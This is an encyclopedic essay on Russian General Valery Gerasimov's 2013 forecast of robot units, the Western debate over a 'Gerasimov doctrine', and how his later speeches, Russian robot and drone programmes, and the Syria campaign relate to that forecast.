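# Valery Gerasimov on robots, autonomy and AI in future war

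## The 2013 article and its forecast of robot units

Valery Gerasimov, a Russian general, has headed the General Staff of the Russian Armed Forces since November 2012. A few months after taking the post, he gave a speech on how war was changing, which led to a newspaper article. Most of the article dealt with uprisings, political pressure and the fading line between war and peace, and that part made him famous in the West. In a short passage on robots, he forecast battlefields full of them and thought that whole robot units might soon fight independently.

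Born in Kazan in 1955, Gerasimov trained at the city's higher tank command school and spent his early career with tank and motorized rifle troops. According to Timothy Thomas (2019) in *General Staff Chief Valery Gerasimov*, a study for the US military's European Command, he graduated from the General Staff Academy in 1997, served in Chechnya soon afterwards, and later commanded the Leningrad, Moscow and Central military districts, which are large regional commands. The journalist Anna Politkovskaya, a fierce critic of the Chechen war, wrote that he had kept "an officer's honor" in it. When President Vladimir Putin made him Chief of the General Staff, he assigned Gerasimov to rearm the forces, improve their structure and command, and stabilize relations with the arms industry. Gerasimov, now 71, still holds the post and has held it longer than anyone else since the revolution of 1917. Since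 January 2023 he has also commanded Russia's forces in Ukraine.

### The General Staff and foresight

The General Staff plans Russia's wars, sets the requirements for its weapons and commands its operations. The US Joint Chiefs of Staff, by contrast, advise the president and do not command troops. According to Thomas's summary, a 2013 decree also makes the General Staff responsible for developing the armed forces and drawing up a national defence plan that binds civilian ministries as well. Its chief's opinion about robots carries more weight than an essayist's because he can turn it into an order for equipment.

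Russian officers treat "foresight", the systematic study of how war will change, as a branch of military science. It guides which operations the army rehearses and which weapons it buys. Thomas (2019), in *The Evolving Nature of Russia's Way of War*, first published in the US Army journal *Military Review* in 2017, counts forecasting among the five basic elements of Russian military thought. The others are trends in the character of war, strategy, the lessons of the past, and what Russians call forms and methods. The practice goes back to Soviet theorists. The Jamestown Foundation's *Russian Military Thought on the Changing Character of War* describes a tradition of constantly revising the picture of likely future wars, which the General Staff's leaders encourage.

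Gerasimov presented his forecast to the Academy of Military Sciences, an association of military scholars separate from the General Staff Academy, the staff college where he had studied. The association meets each February or March, and by long tradition the Chief of the General Staff addresses the opening assembly. According to the NATO Defense College, chiefs have used the occasion to set out the General Staff's view of threats, its evolving concepts and its plans for reform, at first for a domestic audience and increasingly for a foreign one. MEMRI's *Russian First Deputy Defense Minister Gerasimov* lists officials from the Presidential Administration and both houses of parliament, along with civilian scientists, among those at the 2019 meeting.

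The 2013 speech exists in two printed versions. The Academy's journal published it with six tables, under a long title about trends in "the forms and methods of employing armed forces". The weekly *Military-Industrial Courier* ran it on 27 February 2013 as "The Value of Science Is in the Foresight", and most Western readers know only this version. The journalist Robert Coalson translated its key portions into English in 2014, and HuffPost published the translation. *Military Review* printed the article in English in 2016.

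### The argument of the article

Gerasimov starts with the Arab Spring, the uprisings across North Africa and the Middle East that began in late 2010. He suggests that these events may be typical of war in this century, though he concedes it would be easiest to say that they were not war and held no lessons for soldiers. He writes that a thriving state can fall into armed conflict, foreign intervention and civil war within months or even days. Such wars are undeclared and have no clear beginning, but their destruction is comparable to that of any regular war.

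In Gerasimov's account, some states first put political, economic, informational and humanitarian pressure on a target, coordinated with the "protest potential" of its population. They then use covert military means, chiefly information operations and special forces. They turn to open force late, often under the guise of peacekeeping, to secure final success. Gerasimov presented this as a description of what other states, above all the United States, were doing. A year later the British scholar Mark Galeotti coined the label "Gerasimov doctrine". The question behind it is whether Gerasimov was also describing a Russian plan.

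In one of the journal's tables, Gerasimov quantified the shift, putting the ratio of non-military to military methods that states use to resolve conflicts at four to one. Thomas reports this as a ratio of use, which does not measure importance, but Western writers have often cited it as a claim that non-military means are four times as important. Ofer Fridman (2019), in *On the "Gerasimov Doctrine"*, counters that reading with Gerasimov's statement that the role of the armed forces is "not decreasing, but only growing".

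Gerasimov also discusses combat at some length in the article. He writes that mobile groups drawn from several services now share one picture of the battlefield, which removes the pauses an enemy could once exploit. Head-on clashes between large formations are "gradually becoming a thing of the past". Long-range, contactless strikes are becoming the main way to win, and they reach through the whole depth of the enemy's territory. His evidence comes mostly from the American wars against Iraq in 1991 and 2003 and from the Pentagon's plans to hit almost any point on the globe within hours.

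Against a richer opponent, Gerasimov favors asymmetric action, meaning moves that cancel an enemy's advantage without matching it. Special forces working with an internal opposition can open a "permanently operating front" across a whole country. He also points to Libya in 2011, where there was a no-fly zone, a naval blockade and private military contractors working closely with armed rebels. He writes that Russian officers understand regular warfare but have "only a superficial understanding" of asymmetric warfare, and he asks the Academy for a comprehensive theory of it.

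Gerasimov asks the theorists for new forms and methods, an appeal Thomas counts eleven times. Forms are the types of military action, such as a strategic operation or, in Gerasimov's example, peacekeeping abroad. Methods are the ways of carrying out an action, such as the quick movement, small parachute landings and encirclement that Soviet troops worked out in Afghanistan. Elsewhere Thomas defines the terms a little differently, taking forms as military organizations and methods as weapons together with military art. On either definition, someone must still work out what kind of force will use a new weapon and how.

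Gerasimov ends the article by discussing two Soviet theorists. Georgy Isserson had argued before the German invasion of 1941 that future wars would begin without a declaration, with forces mobilized unnoticed long in advance. Gerasimov says that the country ignored him and many people died as a result, so an army must not scorn unorthodox ideas. Aleksandr Svechin held that each war is a unique case with its own logic and that no template will fit it. Gerasimov knows that this view is hard to reconcile with his call for forecasting. He grants that the next war is very hard to predict, but says that "nonetheless, we must" do so.

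### The passage on robots

Gerasimov discusses robots in the middle of the article, under the heading of tasks for military science, where he lists problems he wants scholars to work on. The passage comes after his remarks on Afghanistan and before a question about how many kinds of strategic operation Russia needs. In Coalson's translation it has seven sentences: three statements, three questions, and a final instruction to Russia's military thinkers to start on the questions now.

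Gerasimov begins by saying that automated equipment and research in artificial intelligence are changing how armies fight. Today there are flying drones, he writes, but "tomorrow's battlefields will be filled with walking, crawling, jumping, and flying robots". He then raises the possibility that, in the near future, a fully robotized unit could conduct military operations independently.

Gerasimov stated that robots will be on tomorrow's battlefield, but said only that a robot unit is possible. People who quote the passage as one bold prophecy lose that difference. His firmer prediction is also the more modest one. *Russian Robotics* (Thomas, 2021) notes that armies had already used robots of some kind in combat since at least the Second World War. Using more of them, in more forms, would extend that trend, while a unit with no soldiers in it would be new.

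The wording also depends on the translator. The quotation website Quotewise has another English version, with no translator credited. That makes it weak evidence for what Gerasimov wrote, but comparing the versions shows where an English reader's impression depends on the choice of words.

| Point in the article | Coalson, in HuffPost | Quotewise |
|---|---|---|
| What is changing war | "automated complexes of military equipment" | "military robotic systems" |
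| The robot force | "a fully robotized unit" | "fully robotic formations" |
| How likely it is | "it is possible a … unit will be created" | "it is possible to create" |
| What it could do | "independently conducting military operations" | "conducting independent combat operations" |
| What military theory must supply | "prediction" | "foresight" |

Some of this is harmless. Coalson's "automated complexes" is too vague, since "robotic complex" is the ordinary Russian term for an uncrewed military system with its controls and weapons. His wording makes robots slightly less visible than in the original, as it does earlier in the article, where he has "automatized systems" entering military use and Thomas, who worked from translations by Harold Orenstein, has "robotics". An English reader of the newspaper version could easily think that robots appear only once. In the closing line, using "foresight"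 instead of "prediction" restores the link to the title.

Other differences change the claim. Coalson's sentence means that somebody may create such a unit, whereas the anonymous version means only that it can be done, and an army can have that ability for decades without using it. The plural "formations" also suggests something bigger than "a unit", because English-speaking soldiers usually keep the word for brigades and larger forces, but Gerasimov gave no size.

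The meaning of the whole forecast depends on what "independent" means. A unit that operates "independently" might be one whose machines choose their own actions with no human operator. "Independent combat operations" more easily suggests a unit that fights its own battle without crewed troops beside it, though its operators could be controlling it from thirty kilometres away. Both English versions allow both readings. The Russian term for a robotic complex covers remotely operated machines as well as autonomous ones, so it does not settle the question. In the passage, Gerasimov mentions artificial intelligence only as a field of research. He does not write that it will control the robots, or that a machine will decide when to fire.

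He also left the date open. "Tomorrow" is a figure of speech, and "the near future" could mean five years or twenty-five. Nor did he say what the robots would do. Two other Russian officers, Sergei Chekinov and Sergei Bogdanov, were more concrete in an article later that year, which Thomas summarizes. They expected robots to scout, clear mines, repair weapons, build defences, destroy enemy equipment, decontaminate ground and even coordinate the different branches of an army in combat. Anyone checking Gerasimov's forecast against events has to supply most of these details. Observers can count the robots on a battlefield, but whether a robotized unit has fought "independently" depends on what the word means. A force of remotely piloted machines could meet one definition of the word and not another.

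The three questions are easier to interpret. Gerasimov asks, but does not answer, how to fight under such conditions, what forms and methods would work against a robotized enemy, and what sort of robots Russia needs and how to develop them. Thomas writes in a summary of the speech that robots and drones, together with precision weapons and weapons based on new physical principles, are to become the main means of fighting an enemy. Coalson's text is more cautious, with long-distance strike in general as the main means and the new systems only entering service.

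### Where the forecast came from

In his questions, Gerasimov mentions enemy robots before Russian ones. That order fits one of the six tables in the journal version, which was about American machines. Thomas lists it as "Trends in the Development of Robotic Means in the US Air Force", but in his earlier article he calls it a diagram of US robotics. The air-force heading is a little odd beside walking and crawling machines, and the Russian abbreviations for "armed forces" and "air force" differ by a single letter, so someone may have confused the two.

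Gerasimov's picture of the robot battlefield probably came at least partly from watching the United States, the source of his other trends. Fridman quotes the analyst Charles Bartles, who found Gerasimov's view of future war, including robotics, very similar to the American one. If so, the passage is closer to a threat assessment than to an announcement of a Russian programme. But the table alone is not enough to confirm this. It shows what Gerasimov presented to his audience, and the idea of a unit made up entirely of robots may have been his own or his staff's.

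There was also a Russian source, a decree Putin issued in May 2012, six months before Gerasimov took over. It ordered that modern arms make up 70 percent of the forces' equipment by 2020. Thomas's list of the decree's priorities includes drones and "robotized strike systems", behind nuclear forces, air and space defence, and command systems. The Kremlin had therefore already decided that Russia needed robots when Gerasimov asked what sort it needed.

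Gerasimov had just become chief of the General Staff, after a corruption scandal brought down the previous defence minister, and the Center for Urban History's *Russian Military Thought Throughout the 2010s* (2025) treats the article as his statement of where modernization should go. Fridman, following Bartles, thinks that Gerasimov published in the *Military-Industrial Courier* to reach Russia's political leaders, some of whom had come to believe that a country could win conflicts without its army. On this view, the article was meant to make the case for spending on the armed forces. Fridman is discussing the whole article rather than the robot passage, but his view would explain why Gerasimov was so sure that Russia had to start thinking about robots when he said so little about how they would fight. In closing, Gerasimov told the Academy that Russia must overtake the leading countries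 rather than chase them or copy foreign experience.

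## The dispute over a "Gerasimov doctrine"

For more than a year, hardly anyone in the West noticed Gerasimov's article. In mid-2014, a few months after Russia annexed Crimea, Robert Coalson of the US government-funded broadcaster Radio Free Europe/Radio Liberty sent his translation to Mark Galeotti, who studies Russian security and organized crime. In July Galeotti posted it with his own comments on his blog, *In Moscow's Shadows*, under the title "The 'Gerasimov Doctrine' and Russian Non-Linear War".

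Galeotti coined the phrase "Gerasimov doctrine" because he wanted a snappy title for a post. He recalled in *I'm Sorry for Creating the "Gerasimov Doctrine"* (*Foreign Policy*, 2018) that the post called the phrase "a placeholder" and warned that "it certainly isn't a doctrine", a warning readers forgot when they took up the phrase.

In Russia, "doctrine" has an official meaning. Galeotti explained in a later essay for the *Berlin Policy Journal* that a doctrine sets out which wars the country expects to fight and how it plans to win them, and that everything from weapons purchases to recruitment follows from it. Gerasimov's speech asked scholars to come up with new ideas, so it was not a doctrine in this sense.

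### How the phrase spread

The article became famous after soldiers without insignia, the "little green men", seized Crimea in February 2014 with scarcely a shot. War followed in the Donbas, where separatists, Russian adventurers and special forces fought amid heavy propaganda. People in the West wanted to know where these methods had come from, and a Russian general had apparently described them a year earlier. The Internet Governance Project, an American research group, blames Coalson's employer for presenting remarks about Libya and the Arab Spring as "Putin's plan for Ukraine".

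In 2015 a contributor to *Small Wars Journal*, an online magazine on irregular warfare, treated the "Gerasimov Doctrine" as real doctrine, on a par with Russia's official security strategies. The *Financial Times* called Gerasimov "the general with a doctrine for Russia". Politico wrote in 2017 that Russia's new "chaos theory" of political warfare was "probably being used on you". In *The view from the Kremlin*, a chapter of his book *Russian Political War*, Galeotti lists further cases, including a US Army handbook and Senator Chris Coons, who wrote that Russia had employed the doctrine by waging an undeclared hybrid war on the West.

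Coons's sentence joined two terms that have separate histories. "Hybrid war" was a Western concept before anyone applied it to Russia. *The creation of a threat*, another chapter of the book, quotes a 2015 passage in which the International Institute for Strategic Studies defined Russia's version as "the use of military and non-military tools in an integrated campaign" to achieve surprise and seize the initiative. Russian officers translated the term directly, as *gibridnaya voina*, and use it for what they believe the United States does to other countries. One recently retired General Staff planner told Galeotti in 2014 that Russians had been slow to notice this Western weapon, and even slower to see that the West could use it against them. Clingendael, a Dutch institute of international relations, thinks Western analysts projected their own concept onto Russia.

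Galeotti disowned his label in March 2018, in *Foreign Policy*, and in an academic article, *The mythical "Gerasimov Doctrine" and the language of threat*, for *Critical Studies on Security*. He argued in the article that to English speakers "doctrine" suggests a concrete plan and a disciplined state able to carry it out, whereas he saw Russia as a mess of feuding individuals and interests. He thought the Kremlin used subversion "with greater enthusiasm and less restraint" than others, but he rejected the belief that its methods were unique and that Gerasimov had drawn up the plan for them.

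### What the critics found in the article

*Getting Gerasimov Right* (Bartles, 2015), an article in *Military Review*, begins by noting that Gerasimov published in February 2013, months before the Maidan protests in Kyiv set off the events that led to Russia's annexation of Crimea, and that he could not have foreseen them. Bartles read Gerasimov's article as an exercise in foresight, which is part of Gerasimov's job. In it he set out how Russian security circles saw past, present and future war, and much of what he described was Western practice as Russians understood it. The dates rule out a plan for the Crimea operation, but Gerasimov may still have described a general approach that Russian officers later used.

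Roger McDermott, another specialist on the Russian military, argued in *Does Russia Have a Gerasimov Doctrine?*, published in the US Army journal *Parameters* in 2016, that it does not. Many of the ideas in Gerasimov's article were old. The Jamestown Foundation's study of Russian military thought traces the ideas about technology to theorists such as General Vladimir Slipchenko, who wrote of a "sixth generation" of warfare in which information systems and precision weapons would reduce the role of nuclear arms. Slipchenko predicted in 2002 that any future war would be "non-contact" and come from air and space. Galeotti traces the political ideas back further, to Evgeny Messner, a tsarist officer in exile who wrote in 1931 that sabotage, strikes and unrest would be part of future wars.

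In *Russia's armed forces under Gerasimov, the man without a doctrine* (2020), Kofman doubts that Gerasimov wrote the article. He thinks a few officers cobbled it together from the annual speech, and Galeotti also suspects that someone else wrote the speech. Kofman argues that Gerasimov represents official military thinking but did not originate its main tenets, and that the Kremlin, not the Chief of the General Staff, decides Russia's political strategy. He also points out that since 2011 the armed forces had acquired close to 500 tactical aircraft, over 600 helicopters and enough Iskander ballistic missiles for 13 brigades, which would be strange purchases for an army that expected to win by propaganda.

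If Kofman is right about the authorship, Gerasimov probably did not come up with the robot forecast himself either. That would make it less original but more useful as evidence of what the General Staff expected. *General Valery Vasilyevich Gerasimov* (2025), published by the Indian army think tank CLAWS, takes a higher view of him as a theorist, praising his contribution "in the cognitive domain" and his analysis of "new type warfare".

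Thomas complains that Western readers relied on too few sources, treating three texts as the core of contemporary Russian military thought: Gerasimov's 2013 speech, an article by Chekinov and Bogdanov from later that year, and a 2015 speech by another general, Andrei Kartapolov. They knew Gerasimov's speech mostly from the newspaper, so few saw the journal's table on American robots.

The same thing happened after Galeotti's retraction. When Gerasimov addressed the Academy in March 2019, the *New York Times* reported that he had pitched "information" operations as a form of war. Fridman found that the topic took up one short paragraph of the speech. The rest was largely about new weapons, professional soldiers and operations abroad, and Fridman complains that Western readers missed it. He adds that the US Joint Chiefs of Staff describe information operations in quite similar terms.

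Pavel Felgenhauer's commentary on that speech, the Jamestown Foundation's *A New Version of the Gerasimov Doctrine*, revived the label in its title. But in the text, Felgenhauer called the link between Gerasimov and hybrid warfare misleading, since Gerasimov is a tank general who believes in massed armour, heavy guns, missiles and air power. Stefanovich (2019), writing in the *Moscow Times*, refused to call the speech a second version because the first "never existed".

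### New-generation war

Sergei Chekinov, a reserve colonel, headed the General Staff's Centre for Military Strategic Studies, and Sergei Bogdanov, a retired lieutenant general, worked with him. In *The Nature and Content of a New-Generation War*, Chekinov and Bogdanov (2013) described a future war from start to finish, which Gerasimov had not done. They wrote mostly from the point of view of an unnamed aggressor and based their account on how the United States had fought since the Gulf War of 1991.

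In their account, a war begins long before the fighting, with months of diplomatic, economic, ideological and psychological pressure and a heavy information campaign. The aggressor feeds false data to the other country's leaders, bribes or frightens officials and officers into abandoning their duties, and sends in agents with money and weapons to spread disorder. It may then declare a no-fly zone, impose a blockade and use private military companies alongside the armed opposition. Large-scale reconnaissance and sabotage come immediately before the military phase.

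That phase opens with electronic warfare and an aerospace operation. Precision weapons strike command centres, important industries and the defending forces from a distance, day and night. Ground troops move in only towards the end, to surround and clear any remaining resistance.

Robots belong mainly to the military part of this sequence. *Russia's New Way of War* (Thomas, 2021), a survey of Chekinov and Bogdanov's articles up to 2017, reports their forecast that electronic and aerospace attacks would open a war, supported by cruise missiles, space-based weapons, and reconnaissance by remotely piloted vehicles and robots. These robots, like those that clear mines and decontaminate ground in the 2013 article, work inside a larger operation in which precision weapons do most of the destruction. Chekinov and Bogdanov described no equivalent of Gerasimov's all-robot unit.

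The two articles also differ on the role of open force. Gerasimov places it late in the sequence, after protest and covert action have largely achieved the aim, while Chekinov and Bogdanov describe non-military measures as preparation for a massive high-technology attack.

They are still easy to confuse because both mention no-fly zones, blockades and private contractors. Fridman says that Gerasimov based his article on the pair's writings. He must mean their earlier ones, because their article on new-generation war came out some months after Gerasimov's. Ideas also passed from Gerasimov to the pair. MITRE's *Russian Military Art and Advanced Weaponry* (2021) quotes the pair predicting in 2015 that the differences between strategic, operational and tactical levels, and between attack and defence, would disappear. Gerasimov had made the same point in 2013. These officers shared ideas, and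 it is hard to tell who originated each one.

Western readers turned ideas that Russian military writers shared into a single Russian theory. In April 2014 the Latvian researcher Jānis Bērziņš applied "new generation warfare" to Ukraine. In his summary, the main battlespace was the mind, and a later article in *Small Wars Journal* accepted this as an apt account of Russian strategy. The US Army handbook that Galeotti mentions has "Russian New Generation Warfare" in its title and also uses the term "Gerasimov Doctrine". The emphasis on the mind left little room for the missiles and robots that made up the other half of the war Chekinov and Bogdanov described.

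Russian officers, meanwhile, had dropped the term "new-generation warfare". By 2017 Thomas had not found it in any Russian military publication since the 2013 article. In 2017 Chekinov and Bogdanov themselves wrote only of "new-type war", twelve times by Thomas's count. They described hybrid warfare as something the United States was doing. They also held that political confrontation becomes war only when armed struggle dominates, which conflicts with their reputation as theorists of war without fighting. According to Thomas, neither has published anything since.

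### The case that the article revealed a plan

Some analysts kept a narrower version of the doctrine. The Carnegie Endowment (2019) denied that it was an overarching philosophy but accepted it as an operational concept for pursuing aims that former prime minister Yevgeny Primakov had set in the 1990s. Primakov wanted a world of several great powers, Russian primacy in the post-Soviet states and no further enlargement of NATO. Carnegie also warned, as Kofman and Fridman do, that talk of hybrid tactics obscures Russia's military power. The remaining disagreement is largely about whether to call a set of habits a concept.

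*Hybrid War Theory*, published by the Ukrainian news site EMPR, makes the bolder claim that Russia put Gerasimov's article into practice in Crimea. It notes how well the operation imitated a popular uprising. Moscow at first denied that the soldiers were its own, and it could not admit any casualties because officially there was no war. EMPR concedes that very few people had noticed the article before Crimea, and that none of them had foreseen how it would be applied.

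Much of the method Russia used in Crimea was also older than Gerasimov's article. Galeotti cites a failed Soviet operation in Estonia in 1924 that combined troops without insignia, local proxies and the threat of a full invasion. The Jamestown Foundation's *Myth and Reality*, written within months of the annexation, argued that slogans about "non-linear war" had distracted commentators from the forces Russia used in Crimea, which ranged from conventional troops to special forces. Monaghan (2016), in *The 'War' in Russia's 'Hybrid Warfare'*, also emphasized conventional force. A description that fits Estonia in 1924, Libya in 2011 and Crimea in 2014 is too loose to show that Gerasimov's article guided any of them.

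Galeotti raises a better argument against his own position. Russian military writers have long discussed their own offensive ideas by attributing them to the enemy, so an article about American subversion might really be about Russian subversion. He replies that Russian officers, in print and in conversation, plainly do regard hybrid war as American. He adds that an army cannot hide a working doctrine, because it has to train and buy equipment for it. The second reply is more convincing, since outsiders can check training and purchases more easily than they can check whether officers are sincere.

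Even so, people can copy a method they believe their enemy invented. Gerasimov's request for a theory of asymmetric warfare suggests that he wanted Russia to learn from what he thought he saw. The critics are right that there was no doctrine, but treating the article as only a description of the West makes it seem too innocent. Some people in the Baltic states were also uneasy about the direction of the debate. ICDS (2018), a think tank in Estonia, counted Galeotti's retraction among the "strange turns" of the Western debate, alongside experts' denials that Russia planned to "escalate to de-escalate", that is, to threaten or use nuclear weapons early to end a war on its own terms.

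### Who noticed the robots

Almost nobody in the dispute discussed the robots. Galeotti does not mention them in his book chapter or in the *Berlin Policy Journal*, and neither does Kofman. In Fridman's article the word "robotics" occurs once, in a quotation from Bartles, who mentions it in passing between networked command systems and precision weapons. Believers in the doctrine had even less reason to discuss the passage, because walking and jumping robots do not help explain the soldiers without insignia in Crimea. Thomas is the exception among the analysts. His longer study, also called *Russia's New Way of War*, has one part on Russian military robotics and another on artificial intelligence and quantum technology.

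Gerasimov's comments on robots did get the attention of Robert Work, then US Deputy Secretary of Defense. Work was promoting the Third Offset Strategy, a plan to keep America's military lead partly through autonomous systems and teams of humans and machines. MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, quotes him as saying that Gerasimov had recently described the Russian military as "preparing to fight on a roboticized battlefield". Work cited this as a reason to build more robots. "We're already in this competition whether we like it or not," he said. MeriTalk traces Gerasimov's remark to the 2013 article. If that was the source, Work mistook a forecast for a plan, as others had done with the passages on subversion. Gerasimov had probably taken much of his picture of robot warfare from the Americans.

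## Robots and AI in the later speeches, and Russian robots in Syria

Gerasimov kept discussing robots after 2013, but more soberly. He does not mention the fully robotized unit again in the passages that Western analysts have translated from his later speeches to the Academy of Military Sciences. He treats robots there as one of several new kinds of weapon, and increasingly he means drones. Thomas found mentions of robots in five of the seven speeches from 2013 to 2019, but "no specific direction" apart from the growing importance of drones. Russian officers class drones as robots, so a Russian statement about "robots" may have little to do with ground robots.

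### Robots in the speeches, 2014 to 2019

In 2014 Gerasimov spoke mostly about the General Staff's new legal duties. One of his eleven tables listed changes in the nature of armed struggle, including the large-scale use of special forces, robotic systems and weapons based on "new physical principles", the Russian term for lasers and other unconventional weapons. A year earlier he had placed robots on "tomorrow's battlefields", but now he listed them among the things already changing war. He also named robotics as an area that needed special attention, along with telecommunications, strategic deterrence and aerospace forces.

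Thomas's summaries of the next two speeches don't mention robots. In 2015 Gerasimov drew lessons from the Second World War, chiefly about having a single system of command ready before an attack. The *Military-Industrial Courier* printed the 2016 speech as "On the Syrian Experience", when Russian aircraft had been bombing in Syria for five months. Palacios (2016), in *La doctrina Gerasimov*, describes the speech as a reworking of the 2013 ideas in the light of Ukraine and Syria, in which Gerasimov now spoke of "hybrid war" and "hybrid methods". On Syria itself, he talked about a ceasefire that Russia and the United States were arranging for 27 February. He called for research on strategic operations, on fighting in space and the information domain, and on requirements for weapons and command systems.

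In March 2017 Gerasimov discussed robots again, this time giving reasons to buy them. He said that robotic complexes would make troops more effective and ensure "a substantial reduction in personnel losses". He also called the growing use of robots and drones a feature of contemporary conflicts. Saving soldiers' lives is a long-standing argument for military robots, and it does not require a robot to act on its own.

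On 24 March 2018, Gerasimov addressed the Academy of Military Sciences at its plenary session, held at the General Staff Academy. Some reports confuse the venue with the audience. Defense One's *Russian Military Chief Lays Out the Kremlin's High-Tech War Plans* has him speaking to members of the General Staff Academy, and *Military Review* named that academy in the title of its translation. The Russian Defense Policy blog post *(More) Gerasimov on Future War* (2018) explains the mix-up, and the Foreign Military Studies Office's *Gerasimov on Future War and Modernization Priorities* (2018), a US Army commentary with translated press reports, gives the correct venue and audience.

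Gerasimov told the meeting that future conflicts would feature the broad use of precision weapons and other new arms, "including robotic ones", and that the first targets would be the enemy's economy and system of government. He called these "just the contours" of the most probable war. He also said that "the scale of employing remotely-controlled robotic strike systems is growing". This is the most informative of his translated remarks on the subject of autonomy, because the robots he describes have human operators.

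Gerasimov linked Syria to his argument about subversion and listed robots separately, among new weapons. He said that "independent military specialists", whom he did not name, saw the Syrian conflict as the prototype of a "new generation war". Its main feature, he said, was that Syria's enemies acted against it covertly without being drawn into open fighting.

In the same speech, Gerasimov said that work on new drones that could strike as well as scout was nearly finished. He also said that an automated system shared by all the services would shorten the time from spotting a target to destroying it by a factor of 2 to 2.5. This linking of sensors, command and weapons is known as the reconnaissance-strike loop, and Gerasimov returned to it more often than to robots themselves. He also wanted better defences against drones, which existing air defences struggled to shoot down. Russian Defense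 Policy's *Gerasimov on Future War* (2018) collects the agency quotations from the speech.

The priority given to drones is less clear. Eurasia Daily Monitor's *Is Russia on the Doorstep of the Seventh Military Revolution?* lists uncrewed systems third among five practical steps, while the Foreign Military Studies Office lists strike drones last among four priorities. These rankings seem to come from the people who summarized the speech. Eurasia Daily Monitor also writes that the drones would include models based on new physical principles, but in the agency quotation Gerasimov is describing weapons against drones.

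Artificial intelligence entered the coverage in a similar way. Defense One mentioned it beneath the headline and called the planned reconnaissance-strike system "AI-driven", but in the quotations Gerasimov calls it only "automated". According to a Spanish digest of Gerasimov (2019), in *Russian General Staff Chief Valery Gerasimov's 2018 Presentations to the General Staff Academy*, he described command systems that automate decision-making, weapons control and the transmission of orders as far as possible. Some of that software might use AI, but Gerasimov was talking about sending orders to weapons faster.

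In his March 2019 speech "Vectors of Development of Military Strategy", Gerasimov named the wide use of robotic complexes, "primarily UAVs", as the second of four directions in which strategy should develop. The first was an integrated system of reconnaissance, strike and command. The third was defence against drones and precision weapons, with electronic warfare in the decisive role, and the fourth was the general strengthening of the forces. Working from the fuller journal text, Thomas (2021) finds seven directions in *Russia's Conduct of War*, with robots still second. The long excerpts that MEMRI translated do not mention artificial intelligence. Gerasimov asked scholars to keep "digital technologies, robotization, unmanned aerial systems" and electronic warfare on their agenda, and Thomas had the impression that he was repeating himself because the scholars had not been listening.

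By then Gerasimov had a partial answer to one of his questions from 2013, how to fight a robotized enemy. Russia had faced such an enemy in Syria, where insurgents attacked its air base at Khmeimim with light drones they had bought in shops or built from parts. His answer was jamming and better air defence.

### Orders, plans and deliveries

Gerasimov could ask for robots and approve plans for using them, but others had to fund them and make them work. Putin had set the priorities in his decree of May 2012. On 22 August 2014 the General Staff approved a concept for the use of military robotic complexes up to 2030, which led to a narrower programme for creating advanced robots by 2025. The defence ministry's research directorate and institutes ran studies and trials. Kalashnikov built the Soratnik armoured robot, the Degtyarev Plant built the smaller Nerekhta, and 766 UPTK built the Uran-9.

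In the 2019 speech, Gerasimov said research organizations that analyse military operations were supposed to help write the requirements for a weapon and check on it from first draft to final test. He added that modern weapons are so complex that industry probably could not adjust production quickly once fighting had begun, so the troops must already have everything they need in peacetime.

Deputy Prime Minister Dmitry Rogozin, who oversaw the arms industry, also favored robots. TASS's *Russia stakes on intelligent weapons* (2016) reported his saying in October 2016 that the future of weaponry belonged to robots and drones. He argued that the war in Syria had shown the limits of designs inherited from the Soviet Union. When Defense One asked Galeotti about the 2018 speech, he called Gerasimov "a lobbyist as much as a soldier". He thought that the Kremlin bought old-fashioned hardware partly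 to subsidize the factories, and that Gerasimov was trying to shift a shrinking budget towards reconnaissance, communications and targeting.

The most ambitious figure from these years came from S. Popov, who wrote in the ministry's *Army Journal* in 2017 that robots should make up 30 percent of the army's weapons and equipment by 2025. Thomas, who reports the figure, does not say how Popov counted. If a hand-launched drone counts as much as a tank, an army can come close to 30 percent without any ground combat robots.

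In December 2017, Gerasimov reported in the journal *Military Thought* on how he had carried out Putin's decree. Over five years the forces had received more than 1,800 drones, which went to 38 newly formed units and could scout up to 500 kilometres deep. Thomas's summary of the article gives no comparable number for the robotized strike systems that the decree had also listed. Three months after the article, Defence Minister Sergei Shoigu said that the forces had 1,800 drones, up from 160. Shoigu was counting drones in service and Gerasimov deliveries, so both figures can be right only if the forces had lost or retired some.

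Many of these drones were unreliable. A 2018 article in *Military Thought* counted at least 600 failures under warranty in five years and attributed 80 percent of them to defective commercial components. Up to 80 percent of the drones' parts came from abroad. If the article covers the same drones as Gerasimov's figure, there was about one failure for every three drones delivered, though some drones may have failed more than once.

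The officers' ideas for ground robots were mostly still diagrams. In 2017 A. Kalistratov sketched a robot battalion and a regiment of combat robots for the *Army Journal*, the closest any of these writers came to the robotized unit Gerasimov had forecast. But the regiment would play a supporting role in a larger defence, screening the main force, filling gaps in the line or waiting in reserve, with ordinary motorized rifle troops around it.

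In the same year, P. A. Dul'nev described how robots could attack a town. Drones and light robots would find and hit mortars and machine guns. Under cover of artillery, heavy robots armoured like tanks would break in and fire directly at the defenders, while other machines cleared obstacles and carried explosives to strongpoints. Medium and light robots would protect them and then sweep the area. Dul'nev presented these robots as types that Russia still needed to develop. He noted that existing robots each had their own control system, so they could hardly cooperate, and that none could reliably spot tunnels or mixed minefields.

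Work on autonomy and AI was at a similar stage. American Foreign Policy Council's *The Rise of Russia's Hi-Tech Military* describes Russia as just starting to invest in AI for specific military uses. One product was Unikum, a control system that could direct ten robots at once, assign them roles, move them to good positions and search for targets. Another was Marker, an experimental vehicle designed to choose its own route and weapon after an operator had picked the target. In 2020, seven years after Gerasimov's article, three Russian officers wrote that the army was using single robots for tasks "of limited complexity", such as ambushes and fire support. They proposed using robots in groups in the near future, either independently or alongside ordinary troops.

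### The trials in Syria

*Red Robots Rising* (Bendett, 2017) says Syria and eastern Ukraine gave Russia "a rare opportunity" to operate robots in combat. Gerasimov gave robots a modest place in his own account of the Syrian campaign. *Russian Lessons Learned in Syria* (Thomas, 2020) reports that Gerasimov credited the Aerospace Forces with the greatest share of the work in what he called a "strategy of limited action", the use of a small, mobile force to pursue Russian interests abroad.

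Drones were the clear success. In December 2017 Gerasimov told the journalist Viktor Baranets that 60 to 70 of them were in the air over Syria on an average day. They found targets, corrected artillery fire, guided air strikes, monitored ceasefires and helped make a three-dimensional model of Palmyra. Most were short-range drones that scouted for local commanders, while aircraft and artillery carried out the strikes. In April 2019 a Russian newspaper reported a video of an Orion-E drone carrying two small bombs. Thomas thought the Orion-E might be Russia's first strike drone. Insurgents shot down some of the scout drones, and a Russian website counted 23 losses, most of them in 2018.

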